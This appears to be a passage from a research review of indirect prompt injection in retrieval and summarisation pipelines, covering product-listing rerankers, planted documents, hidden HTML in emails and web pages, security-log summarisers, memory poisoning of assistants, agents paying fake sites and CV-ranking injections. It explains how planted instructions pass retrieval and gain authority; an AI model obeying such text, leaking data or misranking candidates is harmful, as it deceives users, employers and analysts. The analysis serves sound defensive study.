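| Added text | Stage | Reaches top three from 6th position | Reaches top three from 10th position |
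|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Reranker | 31.2% | 66.2% |
| Override | Generator | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| Review-style | Reranker | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| Review-style | Generator | 40.2% | 30.2% |

The reranker was more likely to promote an altered product from the end of its list, and the generator was more likely to recommend one that appeared earlier. In a full pipeline, the reranker can therefore move an altered product from tenth place towards the front, where the generator is more likely to choose it.

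Position may also explain part of the gap in the override text's results. The frozen-context test always put the altered listing in the tenth position, where the reranker was most likely to promote it. In the end-to-end test, a listing that survived retrieval could be in any of the ten positions. Position affected the reranker's treatment of override text about twice as much as its treatment of review-style text, so the frozen-context test would inflate the override text's results more. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

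Rerankers can be trained to demote such documents. Li and colleagues trained one to rank web pages rewritten to attract citations below both the original versions and other relevant pages. They combined it with written guidance for the generator on how to use its sources. Across seven rewriting methods and five models, the combination reduced the average attack success rate from 50.3% to 6.2%, while the generator kept 94% of its use of unmanipulated evidence. The attacks contained no false statements or commands, so the reranker had to recognize them by their presentation, and honest pages can be presented the same way.

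### How far frozen-context tests mislead

Yin and colleagues say that earlier tests substantially overstated how effective injections are. Their results for tenth-place products support this: average generation success across the seven methods fell from 30.0% in the frozen context to 22.7% end to end. For sixth-place products, however, the averages were almost identical, at 32.9% in the frozen context and 33.1% end to end.

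The sixth-place average combines large changes in opposite directions. Override text fell from about 45% to 29%, while review-style text rose from 58% to 66% and reasoning-style text from 56% to almost 70%. A frozen-context test therefore overstates the threat from text that hurts its document's retrieval and can understate the threat from text that helps it. The test is least reliable for comparing different kinds of injection.

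Comparisons with other studies are harder. The review and reasoning styles come from *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected Amazon's top ten results for products in 15 categories, added text to the last item in each list, and gave the list to one of four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the added text, the models largely followed the order of the search results, so the last item had almost no chance of ranking high. With the best version of the text, it reached the top three in 86.6% of trials and first place in 80.3%.

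Most of the gap between those figures and the roughly 50% that Yin and colleagues found exists even without retrieval or reranking. In a setup similar to Jin and colleagues', Yin and colleagues gave ten products directly to Qwen3-8B, with the altered one last, and review-style text reached the top three in only 30% of searches. The studies used different products and prompts, and Jin and colleagues generally had the commercial model under test write and refine the text, which may have made it more persuasive than the text Qwen3-8B wrote.

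In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied only the generation stage, when the seller's page is already among the model's sources. They used 600 shopping requests for products such as baby monitors, air purifiers and office chairs. For each request, they chose a product that was worse than the best available option or failed one of the customer's requirements, then rewrote one source under the seller's control. The most effective of 22 kinds of manipulation put the product in the top three 83.2 percentage points more often than a truthful rewrite did.

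The SafeGEO test measures harm more directly than Yin and colleagues' work does. Their tenth-place test used equal numbers of products from the four relevance labels, so a quarter of the products were exact matches for the search. If injected text gets an exact match recommended, the seller gains an unfair advantage, but the customer may still receive a suitable product. Review-style and reasoning-style text worked across all four labels, including irrelevant products, whereas TAP was markedly weaker for irrelevant ones.

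### When the document starts out irrelevant

A seller who edits a listing starts with a document that already matches the search, but a newly planted document may not match it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a paper by Chang, Bao and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, tested this harder case on 11 public collections of about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, covering subjects such as medicine, finance and fact-checking. For each of 100 searches per collection, the researchers added one document containing an injected instruction and checked whether an embedding-based retriever ranked it in the top five.

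The retriever never selected the plain instruction in any of the 11 collections. Adding the search terms to the document helped only modestly, with the retriever selecting it about 20% of the time in one collection of arguments. When the added text was optimised to match a particular search, the retriever selected the document almost every time in most collections and usually more than 80% of the time in the most difficult ones.

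To enter the top five results, a planted document had to score higher than the fifth-best genuine document. Its success depended on how well that genuine document matched the search, and the number of documents in the collection made no visible difference. In MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, the fifth genuine result had an average similarity of 0.75 in searches where the optimised document got through and as much as 0.82 where it failed. In a medical collection where the average was about 0.64, the optimised document never failed. A collection with many good answers to a question is therefore harder to attack than one of the same size with few.

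Yin and colleagues' override listings survived retrieval more often than Chang and colleagues' plain document, in 50.5% of searches with BM25 and 68.0% with dense retrieval. The main reason is that an override listing kept the product's title and description, which had placed it in the top ten before the instruction was added. The instruction weakened the listing's match with the search, but often not enough to push it out of the top ten. The plain document contained only an instruction, so it had almost nothing in common with the search. It also had to reach the top five instead of the top ten.

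In both papers, whether injected text gets past the retriever depends largely on how well the document containing it matches the search. A seller can use a real product listing to get that match, and a job applicant can use a real CV. An outsider who emails a company's assistant has to create the match. Chang and colleagues show that this can be done, so an organisation can't assume that its retriever will filter out unrelated documents.

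The attacker knew the target search in advance, although rephrasing the search lowered retrieval by less than ten percentage points in most collections. Knowing which embedding model the system used mattered more. In one test, text optimised for a small open model got the document retrieved in only 10% of searches when the system used OpenAI's embedding model.

Retrieval also did not guarantee that an attack would succeed. In an email assistant based on GPT-4o, the optimised documents reached the top five for every question, but the assistant gave the planted answer in no more than 16% of cases. A system of several cooperating agents, also based on GPT-4o, ran a harmful program delivered by email in up to 80% of trials. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the program may have treated it as coming from another, trusted agent, since it saw neither the original email nor the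 user's request.

Chang and colleagues did not test reranking or hybrid search, which combines keywords with vectors. Text that brings a document's vector close to the search query's may share few words with the query, so a keyword component could lower the document's rank. A language-model reranker might rank the document lower because it is irrelevant, or it might follow the planted instruction and rank it higher. We therefore can't tell from their results how often such documents would survive the full pipeline that Yin and colleagues used.

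### One model and one kind of search

The product test used Qwen3-8B for both language-model stages, so the figures may not apply to other models. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same four researchers, tested a similar override instruction on a wider range of rerankers, using lists of four passages. When the instruction was at the end of a passage, Qwen3-8B ranked that passage first in 38% of cases. Qwen3-14B did so in 97%, and Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini in almost all.

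Larger models were generally more susceptible, though not in every test. Flan-T5 was much more resistant, choosing the altered passage less than 8% of the time when it compared passages in pairs or sets of four. The researchers suggest that its separate encoder, which processes the whole input before the model generates anything, may protect it. However, Flan-T5 failed to produce valid rankings when asked to order a whole list, so it could not simply replace Qwen3-8B in the product pipeline.

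The 15% success rate for override text could therefore be much higher with a more susceptible reranker. But retrieval limits that rate regardless of the language model. For products that start in tenth place, the override text could succeed in at most 50.5% of searches with BM25 or 68.0% with the dense retriever, because in the remaining searches the listing never reaches the reranker.

The effect of an instruction's position in a document also varied by model. When Qwen3 models chose the best of four passages, an instruction to change the standard of relevance typically worked about 20 percentage points better at the end of a passage than at the start. For Llama-3.3-70B, its position made almost no difference. The product test always put the override text at the end of the listing, so it may have used the more effective position for Qwen3-8B.

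These results come from product listings, and Yin and colleagues caution that systems in health care or finance may have different documents, ranking signals and user needs. Their pipeline used only titles and bullet points, whereas a working shop can also consider ratings, brand reputation and past sales. Sellers can't easily change these signals by editing a listing, which could lower the ranking of a product that its text would otherwise promote. The pipeline also had no detector for altered listings. The researchers trained a small one on examples of the seven attacks, and it recognised nearly all of those listings.

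## Web pages and security logs: what a summary passes on

In many systems, documents that pass retrieval and reranking go to a summariser, and later stages receive only its summary. An injected line can then affect the result only through its effect on the summary.

The summariser may drop the injected line, as it drops most of a long document, or report it as suspicious. As in the hiring example, it may also copy the line into its summary, or follow it and produce a false summary that looks ordinary.

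A false summary of this kind can be very hard to notice. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney tested an email summariser he had built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Gibney works for Forcepoint, a security company that sells email and web filtering. He prepared two invoice emails that looked almost the same on the recipient's screen. One contained 472 characters of hidden text, nearly half of the 1,009 characters the model received.

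The summariser processed each email ten times. All ten summaries of the altered email gave a false date and an amount more than five times the real one. They also left out the real deadline and a person named in the visible text. None mentioned the hidden text. Because each summary used only the false version, it contained no contradiction that might have made a reader suspicious.

The ten-out-of-ten result is weaker evidence than it appears. Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to 0, so the ten runs were nearly identical. He also tested only one altered email, on a summariser with no safeguards. Larger tests are needed to estimate how often summarisers fail this way.

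### How often summarisers follow instructions in web pages

A web page's HTML, the code that a browser turns into the visible page, can contain text that visitors don't see, such as programmers' comments, descriptions for search engines and passages that the browser never displays. For *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) built 282 web pages, half of them clean and half with an instruction hidden in the HTML. They gave two models each page's full HTML and visible text and asked for a one-paragraph summary.

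Verma and Yadav then judged by hand whether the hidden instruction had influenced each summary. They counted 41 successful injections in 140 altered pages for Meta's Llama 4 Scout (29%) and 22 in 140 for Google's Gemma 9B IT (16%).

| Where the instruction was | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B IT |
|---|---|---|
| Description for search engines | 17 | 6 |
| HTML comment | 12 | 7 |
| Fully transparent text | 10 | 9 |
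| Hidden script | 2 | 0 |

The researchers also tried four other hiding places, including image descriptions and labels for screen readers, and none of the successes came from those.

These rates count any influence on the summary, including kinds that a reader would spot at once. In Verma and Yadav's example, the hidden text made the model write like a pirate. They also compared clean and altered summaries by the similarity of their embeddings, which averaged about 0.70 for both models. They treat this as further evidence of damage, but two summaries of the same clean page would also differ somewhat, and they give no figure for that. This measure also didn't distinguish the two models, although one followed the instructions almost twice as often, so the manual counts are more informative.

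*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 different instructions that people had put on real websites. The researchers gave each instruction's original page, in four formats, to 13 models and inspected all 5,200 results by hand.

| Models | Runs | Followed the instruction | Flagged it | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 57 (4.8%) | 195 (16.2%) |
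| Medium open models | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 414 (20.7%) | 284 (14.2%) |
| Large open models | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 166 (13.8%) | 144 (12.0%) |
| Closed models | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 201 (25.1%) | 31 (3.9%) |

Overall, the models followed the instruction in 81 runs (1.6%) and flagged it in 838 (16%). In about 70% of runs, they produced a summary that did neither. In six runs, a model did both, for example by warning about the instruction and then switching to German as instructed. A warning therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of the summary is sound.

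Models followed the instruction most often when they received the page as plain text (3.9% of runs), less often as HTML (1.1%) and least often as the server's entire raw response (0.2%). Khodayari and colleagues explain that HTML marks a passage as part of a comment or an invisible block, while in plain text it looks like any other sentence on the page. Extracting text from PDFs removes the same kind of clue.

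Page length and text extraction both complicate that comparison. In 20% of HTML runs and 26% of raw-response runs, the page exceeded the model's limit and caused an error, so some of the apparent resistance in those formats is a failure to produce a summary. Stripping a page to plain text normally removes comments and technical headers, so some of the 100 instructions probably never reached the models in that format. Among those that did, the success rate would be higher than 3.9%.

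The gap between Verma and Yadav's 29% and the 1.6% in the larger test comes mostly from the instructions. Verma and Yadav wrote theirs to affect a summary and put them on short, artificial pages. Many of the real instructions in the larger test had other purposes, such as making a bot return random numbers, or other targets, such as customer-service systems. The format doesn't explain the gap, since Verma and Yadav's models also received full HTML. An organisation that summarises ordinary web pages will mostly encounter the less effective kind of instruction, but an attacker who targets its summariser specifically can write more effective ones.

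### What people have put on the public web

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (separate site addresses) in the sample.

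These figures are a lower bound because a phrase search misses unusual wording and most other languages. It also misses data injections, so the figures are best compared with the roughly one in 1,400 hireEZ CVs that contained a hidden instruction, rather than the 1% with hidden text of any kind. Hidden instructions were still far more common in the CVs, perhaps because every applicant has a personal reason to influence the reader.

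Site operators had placed about 81% of the web injections themselves. More than half of those were in HTTP headers, which servers send with a page but browsers don't display. Many operators were apparently trying to control automated visitors. Across Common Crawl and two smaller sources, Khodayari and colleagues counted about 4,000 injections meant to protect a site's data, 3,000 to identify AI bots and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

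Google ran a similar scan of Common Crawl. Its researchers searched for known phrases, used Google's Gemini model to classify the matches, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, requests that AI summaries include extra context, attempts by businesses to promote themselves, and attempts to keep bots away. A small number were malicious attempts to steal data or delete files, but most of these looked to the researchers like experiments by individual site owners.

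Google's most quoted result is a 32% increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. The company published no absolute count, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. The figure also compares only two points, three months apart, which is weak evidence for a trend.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live web pages that Forcepoint's monitoring flagged. One contained instructions for sending $5,000 through a payment service, and another contained an instruction to write a poem about corn. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using indirect prompt injection as a weapon. The pages show that people publish such instructions, some plainly meant to cause harm, but Sewani reports no case in which a model followed them.

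He also argues that the same wording on several sites points to organised tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Khodayari and colleagues' larger collection suggests that much of the repetition comes from site operators copying one text across their own pages. In that collection, 54 templates account for 95% of cases, but four of the ten most widespread templates each came from a single host, where the text appeared on hundreds of pages. Another template appeared on more than a thousand hosts, so shared tools may explain some of the repetition.

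### When the model can act on a page

An agent that can use tools may do more damage than a summariser. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes two fraudulent websites and how 26 models responded to them. Zscaler is a security company that sells protection against such sites. Its researchers tested the models in a closed environment without real money, giving each one a browser and, for the first site, a payment method with no spending limit.

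The first site was made to look like software documentation, and its text said that users needed a $3 licence to fix an error. Four of the 26 models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hidden text repeated an offer that human visitors could also see, so a model that paid may have followed a hidden instruction, or it may just have treated a false statement about the licence as true, as a person might.

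The second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text described the site as the authoritative source. When the researchers supplied the real DeBank site as well, all 26 models recognised the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake one when it appeared among several other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. Supplying the real site made the test easier. A working agent has to find that site through its own search, and the fraudsters had filled the fake site with search terms so that it would rank well.

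Zscaler gives one verdict per model and doesn't report how many times it tested each one. A model that paid in 5% of attempts would pass a single trial 19 times out of 20, so the 22 models that didn't pay aren't necessarily safe. The results also apply only to the model versions and instructions tested. The two Llama models date from 2024, but Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 are newer, so the weakness isn't confined to old systems. These results don't give a general failure rate for the models that companies use now, because the rate can be very different with another task or set of attacks.

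### An experiment with security logs

Security teams use summarisers to cope with logs, the records that computers keep of events such as logins and web requests. Outsiders can write some of the text in these logs. A request to a web server includes a user-agent field, which names the browser or program that sent it, but the sender can put any text there. The server logs that text next to facts it recorded itself, such as the time.

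*The blind sentinel*, self-published online by the Emerging Evaluations Project, reports a test of a RAG summariser for security logs. The project planted text in the user-agent field that was meant to make the summary direct the security team to an attacker's email address. The user asked for a summary of login problems and of attempts to reach files outside a website's public folders.

The researchers used batches of 10, 50 or 100 log entries. At each batch size, they put the planted text in a single entry, in several entries, or in one entry disguised with security vocabulary to resemble an event the user had asked about. They ran each of these nine conditions 50 times on each of five small open models, for 2,250 runs in all. The attack succeeded in 362 runs (16.1%). The table shows the success rate in each condition, averaged over the five models.

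| Batch | Single entry | Repeated entries | Disguised entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 log entries | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 log entries | 0.0% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 log entries | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The four zeros have two causes. The retriever never selected the disguised entry from the batch of 50 or the single entry from the batch of 100, so the models never saw them. It selected the single entry from the batch of 50 and the disguised entry from the batch of 100 every time, but no model followed either one. An earlier version of the experiment didn't record retrieval, so these cases looked the same in its results. A company that tested only the final summaries might wrongly conclude that its model had resisted text it never received.

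The 16.1% average depends heavily on which conditions the researchers chose. Two of the nine conditions produced 80% of the successes, and both used batches of 10. The Emerging Evaluations Project suggests that ordinary entries dilute the planted one in larger batches, but it warns against relying on this dilution, because analysts often narrow a search to a few suspicious events. A small company with little traffic may also have short logs.

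The retrieval results are less reliable than one would expect from 2,250 runs. Every retrieval rate in the report is either 0% or 100%, which suggests that each condition used one fixed set of logs. If so, the 250 runs in a condition repeat a single retrieval result. Differences between the sets could explain why the retriever missed the disguised entry among 50 logs but found it among 100, which batch size alone doesn't explain. Using other logs could easily change which conditions have a 0% rate.

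Injecting more text does not necessarily make an attack more dangerous. In the smallest batch, repeating the planted text lowered its success rate from 60.4% to 13.6%. The researchers suggest that the models treated the repeated text as noise, but they didn't test this.

Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B followed the planted text in about 26% of runs, Llama 3.1 8B in 13.8%, Gemma 2 9B in 11.8% and Phi-3 Mini in 2.4%. The researchers caution that a model may score well because it is bad at following instructions in general, which would also make it a worse summariser. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and the prompt contained no warning about instructions in logs. In Khodayari and colleagues' test, small models were the most likely to follow injections, so these rates probably overstate the risk with a larger model.

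The report used automatic rules to decide which summaries counted as successful attacks, but it doesn't specify those rules. A rule that only searched for the attacker's address would also count a summary that mentioned the address to warn about it. The examples in the report, though, are clearly successful attacks. In one, Mistral 7B presented the attacker's address as the contact required by the security team's own protocol. An analyst reading that summary would have no reason to think the recommendation came from the attacker.

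### How a summary loses track of its sources

The log summary mixed up two authors. This can happen even when the text contains no instruction. For example, a company might use one model to summarise suppliers' websites and another to recommend a supplier. A visitor might leave a comment about a safety audit below one supplier's product page.

| Stage | Text | What it shows about the source |
|---|---|---|
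| Web page | Comment signed "Dana": "They passed their fire-safety audit in March." | An unknown visitor wrote it |
| Summary | "The supplier makes warehouse shelving and passed a fire-safety audit in March." | It came from somewhere on the website |
| Recommendation | "Our review found that the supplier meets fire-safety requirements." | It appears to be the company's own finding |

The summary is accurate in that the page does contain the claim, but it loses provenance, the record of which source each statement came from and who controls that source. The recommending model can't restore this record because the summary doesn't distinguish the visitor's claim from the supplier's product description. If Dana works for the supplier, or the audit never happened, the mistake is now in a document that a manager may sign.

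*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that update their own memory and behaviour, calls this provenance loss. It uses "safety attribute laundering" for the further step in which the changed text appears to have more authority than its source justifies, as when Dana's comment becomes a finding. According to the survey, later components can have the exact claim but be unable to determine whether it came from a web page, a user's preference, a model's guess or an official policy. Checking the wording at that stage can't recover the source information that the summary dropped.

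Summarising causes this loss even when nobody is attacking. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested claims of authorisation that were labelled as reported by the requester and not verified by anyone. Five models compressed such text for storage in an assistant's memory, and two annotators judged whether the label's meaning had survived. The claim itself typically remained, but the label's meaning was lost in 36% of cases with Mistral-7B, 44% with Qwen2.5-14B, 60% with Qwen2.5-7B, 66% with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 90% with Llama-3.1-8B.

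These models are also small, and a larger one might keep more of the labels. But the task itself leads to the loss, because a summariser has to cut words, and "according to an unverified comment" adds length without adding information about the subject. An attacker can benefit by planting a modest, clearly attributed claim and leaving the summariser to remove the attribution.

Software can preserve some provenance if it keeps the sources separate before summarising. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) deals with coding agents, which replace a long conversation with a summary when they run out of space in the context window. The summary may attribute to the user a request that came from a file. The paper's remedy is to keep the user's original messages and have ordinary code, not a language model, check every claim the summary attributes to the user against those messages. Claims without support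 stay in the summary but lose the attribution.

A check that requires an exact match with the user's words rejects most legitimate claims, because good summaries paraphrase. The more successful version measures whether a claim is closer to the untrusted text than to anything the user wrote. For example, a user might ask the agent to fix a login test, and a file might contain a note claiming that the user has approved deleting old records. If that approval appears in the summary, its wording will be much closer to the file than to the user's request, so the software can remove the attribution to the user.

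Another approach attaches sources to each sentence. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a multi-document summariser that extracts individual claims and records the exact position of the passage behind each. It then builds the summary from those claims and drops any sentence whose references are faulty. In the shelving example, a reader could follow the reference from the audit claim to Dana's comment and judge how much to trust it.

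According to the paper, provenance guarantees little about a claim's accuracy. The reference leads to a real passage, but the summariser may have misrepresented it or combined two slightly different claims. A false claim can also have a correct reference. Provenance shows the reader which source to question, but someone still has to check it.

### Summaries saved to memory

Many assistants save summaries of past conversations and use them later, so injected text can outlast the session in which the assistant processed it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The text may stay in a document, email or calendar invitation and take effect whenever a search happens to retrieve it, or it may enter the assistant's own memory, which the software adds to new conversations whatever the user asks about. In the second case, the attack no longer depends on a search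 finding the text. The paper describes text in memory as guaranteed to return, although the model may still ignore it.

In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated how a prompt injection can enter an agent's memory. The researchers built a travel assistant with Amazon's Bedrock Agents service and turned on the service's memory feature. At the end of each session, a language model summarised the conversation. The software stored the summary for as long as the developer chose, up to 365 days, and added it to the system instructions of later sessions.

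In the demonstration, a user asked the assistant to open a web page that contained hidden instructions. The assistant's reply looked normal. When the session ended, the summariser recorded the user's goals and the assistant's actions as intended, but it also included the page's instructions in the summary. When the user returned days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and, with no visible sign, sent the details to a server controlled by the researchers, who were acting as the attacker.

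The text gained authority at each step. It began as content on an unknown web page, became part of a summary of the user's own conversation, and ended up among the system instructions, which models are trained to give the most weight. A detector that inspected only the second conversation would have found a normal request from the user, while the planted text was in the part of the prompt that the operator is supposed to control.

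Amazon's default settings may have helped the attack succeed. The default summarising prompt included an instruction never to forget any detail of the conversation, and the software automatically saved every topic in the summary. Unit 42 had also not turned on Bedrock's optional safeguards. Amazon replied that its filter for prompt attacks is an effective protection when turned on. Unit 42 agrees that the built-in protections can stop this particular attack, but it published no results with them on. It also sells a competing product. The demonstration proves that an attack can work this way but doesn't measure how often it would succeed.

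Companies have tried to plant marketing in AI assistants' memories. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Some of these prompts ask for a summary and also tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, the researchers found about 50 different prompts like this from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products.

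Unlike the other injections in this section, these buttons don't need a retriever or summariser to select the text, because the link puts it directly in the user's message box. Role tags would therefore label the text as the user's, even though someone else wrote it and the user may never have read it. Training a model to distrust web pages would not help, because the text would not be labelled as coming from one.

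If the assistant saves the note, the effect resembles Unit 42's case on a smaller scale. A later request for advice on software or investments could produce a recommendation that the company planted weeks before. Microsoft doesn't report how often this happens. Its researchers counted attempts in links sent by email, and they say success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Most assistants also let users delete unfamiliar entries in the memory settings, but users can't delete a bad summary once the software has passed it to another system.

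Few studies measure what happens to injected text at each stage of a chain of models. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), a set of tests for agents with memory or scheduled tasks, separates how often an agent stores planted text from how often the text later takes effect. The distinction matters for choosing a defence. Suppose one agent stores planted text in 90% of cases and acts on 10% of what it has stored, while another stores it in 10% of cases and acts on 90%. Both act on planted text 9% of the time, but the first agent needs better control over what enters its memory, and the second over how it uses what it has stored.

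*AgentWorm* (2026) found that as planted text passed through one model after another, its claims to authority weakened and its instructions became vaguer. Repeated rewriting may therefore weaken an instruction that depends on exact wording. It is less likely to affect a plain factual claim, since "passed its fire-safety audit" can be paraphrased several times and keep its meaning.

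## CV ranking: how injected text moves a score

Unlike a summary, a scorer's output may be only a number or a position in a list, with no sentences to compare with the original document. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured how far one added sentence can move a candidate in such a list. When all the candidates had equal experience, a sentence of plain praise usually moved a candidate to or near the top of DeepSeek-V3.2's ranking.

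### One added sentence

The researchers used ten synthetic CVs and a real advertisement for an IT support specialist with at least five years' experience. In each round, they gave a model the advertisement and all ten CVs in random order and asked it to rank the candidates from 1 (best) to 10 without ties. They then added a sentence near the top or bottom of a CV and compared the new ranking with the original.

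They tested two sentences. The first called the candidate exceptionally well qualified but named no skill or achievement, so it is a very mild data injection. The second was an instruction injection that told the model to rank the candidate above everyone else, whatever the CV contained.

Rank gain measures how far the candidate moved:

rank gain = rank without the sentence − rank with the sentence

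A candidate who moves from seventh to third gains four places, and a negative gain means the candidate fell. The success rate is the share of cases with a gain above zero, so moving up one place counts as much as moving up six. The researchers ran 100 rounds with a single altered CV on each of two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

### Candidates with equal experience

In one set of tests, all ten candidates had five years' experience.

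| Model | Added sentence | Average rank gain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.2 places | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instruction | 4.1 places | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.6 places | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instruction | 2.4 places | 59.7% |

An average gain of 4.2 places out of ten is close to the maximum. The ranks from 1 to 10 average 5.5, so a sentence that always put its candidate first would gain 4.5 places on average. The success rate can't exceed 90%, because a candidate who is already first can't move up. With praise added, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the candidate 1.3 on average. Both sentences came so close to the maximum that this test can't show which has the stronger effect on DeepSeek-V3.2.

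The design favours the injection because the CVs differed in far fewer ways than real applicants do. They followed one template and gave the same amount of experience, so the model had little basis for preferring any of them, and even an empty compliment could break the tie.

GPT-4o-mini's two figures for praise look odd together. If only 7.4% of cases improved and the average gain across all cases was 0.638 places, the improved cases must have gained an average of at least 8.6 places (0.638/0.074), when the most a candidate can gain is nine. Either praise did nothing in most cases and occasionally moved a candidate from the bottom of the list to the top, or one of the figures is wrong.

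### A weaker candidate among stronger ones

In a mixed pool, five candidates had ten years' experience and five had the required minimum of five years. Baxi and colleagues added a sentence to one CV at a time, as before.

| Model | Added sentence | Gain with ten years' experience | Gain with five years' experience | Success rate with five years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 1.5 | 3.0 | 41.0% |
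| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instruction | 2.0 | 6.5 | 93.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instruction | 1.0 | 2.6 | 45.6% |

The less experienced candidates gained more partly because they had more room to rise. If a model ranks the five stronger candidates first, their average rank is 3 and they can gain at most two places on average. The other five have an average rank of 8 and can gain up to seven. DeepSeek-V3.2's average gains with the instruction are near both limits, which suggests that it moved almost any candidate whose CV contained the instruction to the top.

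Baxi and colleagues write that injection can "occasionally" let a weaker candidate outrank a stronger one, which understates the effect of the instruction on DeepSeek-V3.2. Five candidates out of ten can't have an average rank worse than 8, so a gain of 6.5 places left the weaker candidate with an average rank of 1.5 or better, which required overtaking nearly everyone with twice the experience.

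"Occasionally" fits the results for praise better. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved the praised weaker candidate up in only 41% of cases, but by at least 7.4 places on average when it did. The average gain of three places therefore combines many cases with no improvement and fewer cases with large jumps.

The study measured quality only by years of experience, and every candidate met the minimum. The results show that an added sentence can outweigh five extra years of experience, but they don't show that it can get an unqualified person hired.

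### When several candidates inject

The researchers also added the same sentence to between two and ten CVs at once, using 30 rounds and every combination of candidates. In the equal pool, the benefit on DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank steadily as more CVs contained the sentence, and the success rate approached zero once about eight of the ten did. GPT-4o-mini followed the same pattern with the instruction, but praise had little effect on it regardless of how many CVs contained it.

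Part of this decline is arithmetic. Suppose that k candidates inject and the model puts all of them ahead of the rest. Their average rank is then (k + 1)/2, which gives:

average gain = 5.5 − (k + 1)/2 = (10 − k)/2

The gain is 4.5 places when one candidate injects text, 2.5 when five do, one when eight do and zero when ten do. It shrinks as more candidates inject text, even if the model remains just as easy to influence, because only one candidate can be first.

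The success rate fell further than this competition alone would explain. If the model had ranked eight injectors ahead of the other two candidates and otherwise kept the original order, about two-thirds of the injectors would have moved up. The actual rate was near zero, which suggests that the sentence also loses its effect when most CVs contain it, perhaps because it no longer distinguishes any candidate.

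Baxi and colleagues conclude that screening becomes more resilient as injection spreads, but they didn't measure what happened to candidates who injected nothing. When a single candidate rises by 4.2 places, the other nine fall by almost half a place on average.

A single injector is also the more realistic case at present. If about 1% of CVs contain hidden text, as in hireEZ's collection, roughly 90% of ten-person pools have no injected CVs and nearly all the rest have exactly one.

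### How a small shift changes a decision

Employers usually interview every candidate above a cut-off score or a fixed number from the top of the list, so a change in score matters only if it moves someone into or out of that group.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) provides realistic scores for an example. The researchers tested four open models on 210 synthetic CVs, many of which lacked required qualifications or had extra ones that the employer preferred. For a backend software engineer's job, MiniMax-M3 gave the CV that met every requirement an average of 72.0 out of 100. The average fell to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications.

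Suppose an employer sets the cut-off at 65, and an injected line adds six points to any CV's score. The six points and the third candidate below are invented for illustration.

| Candidate | Score without the line | Score with the line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every requirement | 72.0 | 78.0 | Shortlisted either way |
| Lacks three required qualifications | 59.5 | 65.5 | Shortlisted only with the line |
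| Has little relevant experience | 45.0 | 51.0 | Rejected either way |

The line only has to add 5.5 points to bring the second candidate up to the cut-off, less than half the 12.5 points that separate the two candidates' CVs. In general, if the cut-off is T and the line adds s points, the result changes for candidates who would have scored at least T − s but less than T. A company that tested this line might consider an average shift of six points harmless, but a shift of that size would change the result for everyone who would otherwise have scored from 59 to just under 65.

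The selection rule also affects whom the injected line harms. With a cut-off score, the employer interviews one extra person. If there are only five interview places and the line lifts the sixth candidate above the fifth, an honest applicant loses an interview.

Cut-offs don't transfer well between models. Roy and colleagues found the score that best separated each model's own "shortlist" and "reject" decisions. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A score of 60 therefore corresponds to "shortlist" for the first two models and "reject" for the other two. An employer who changed models but kept the old cut-off could change many outcomes without any injection.

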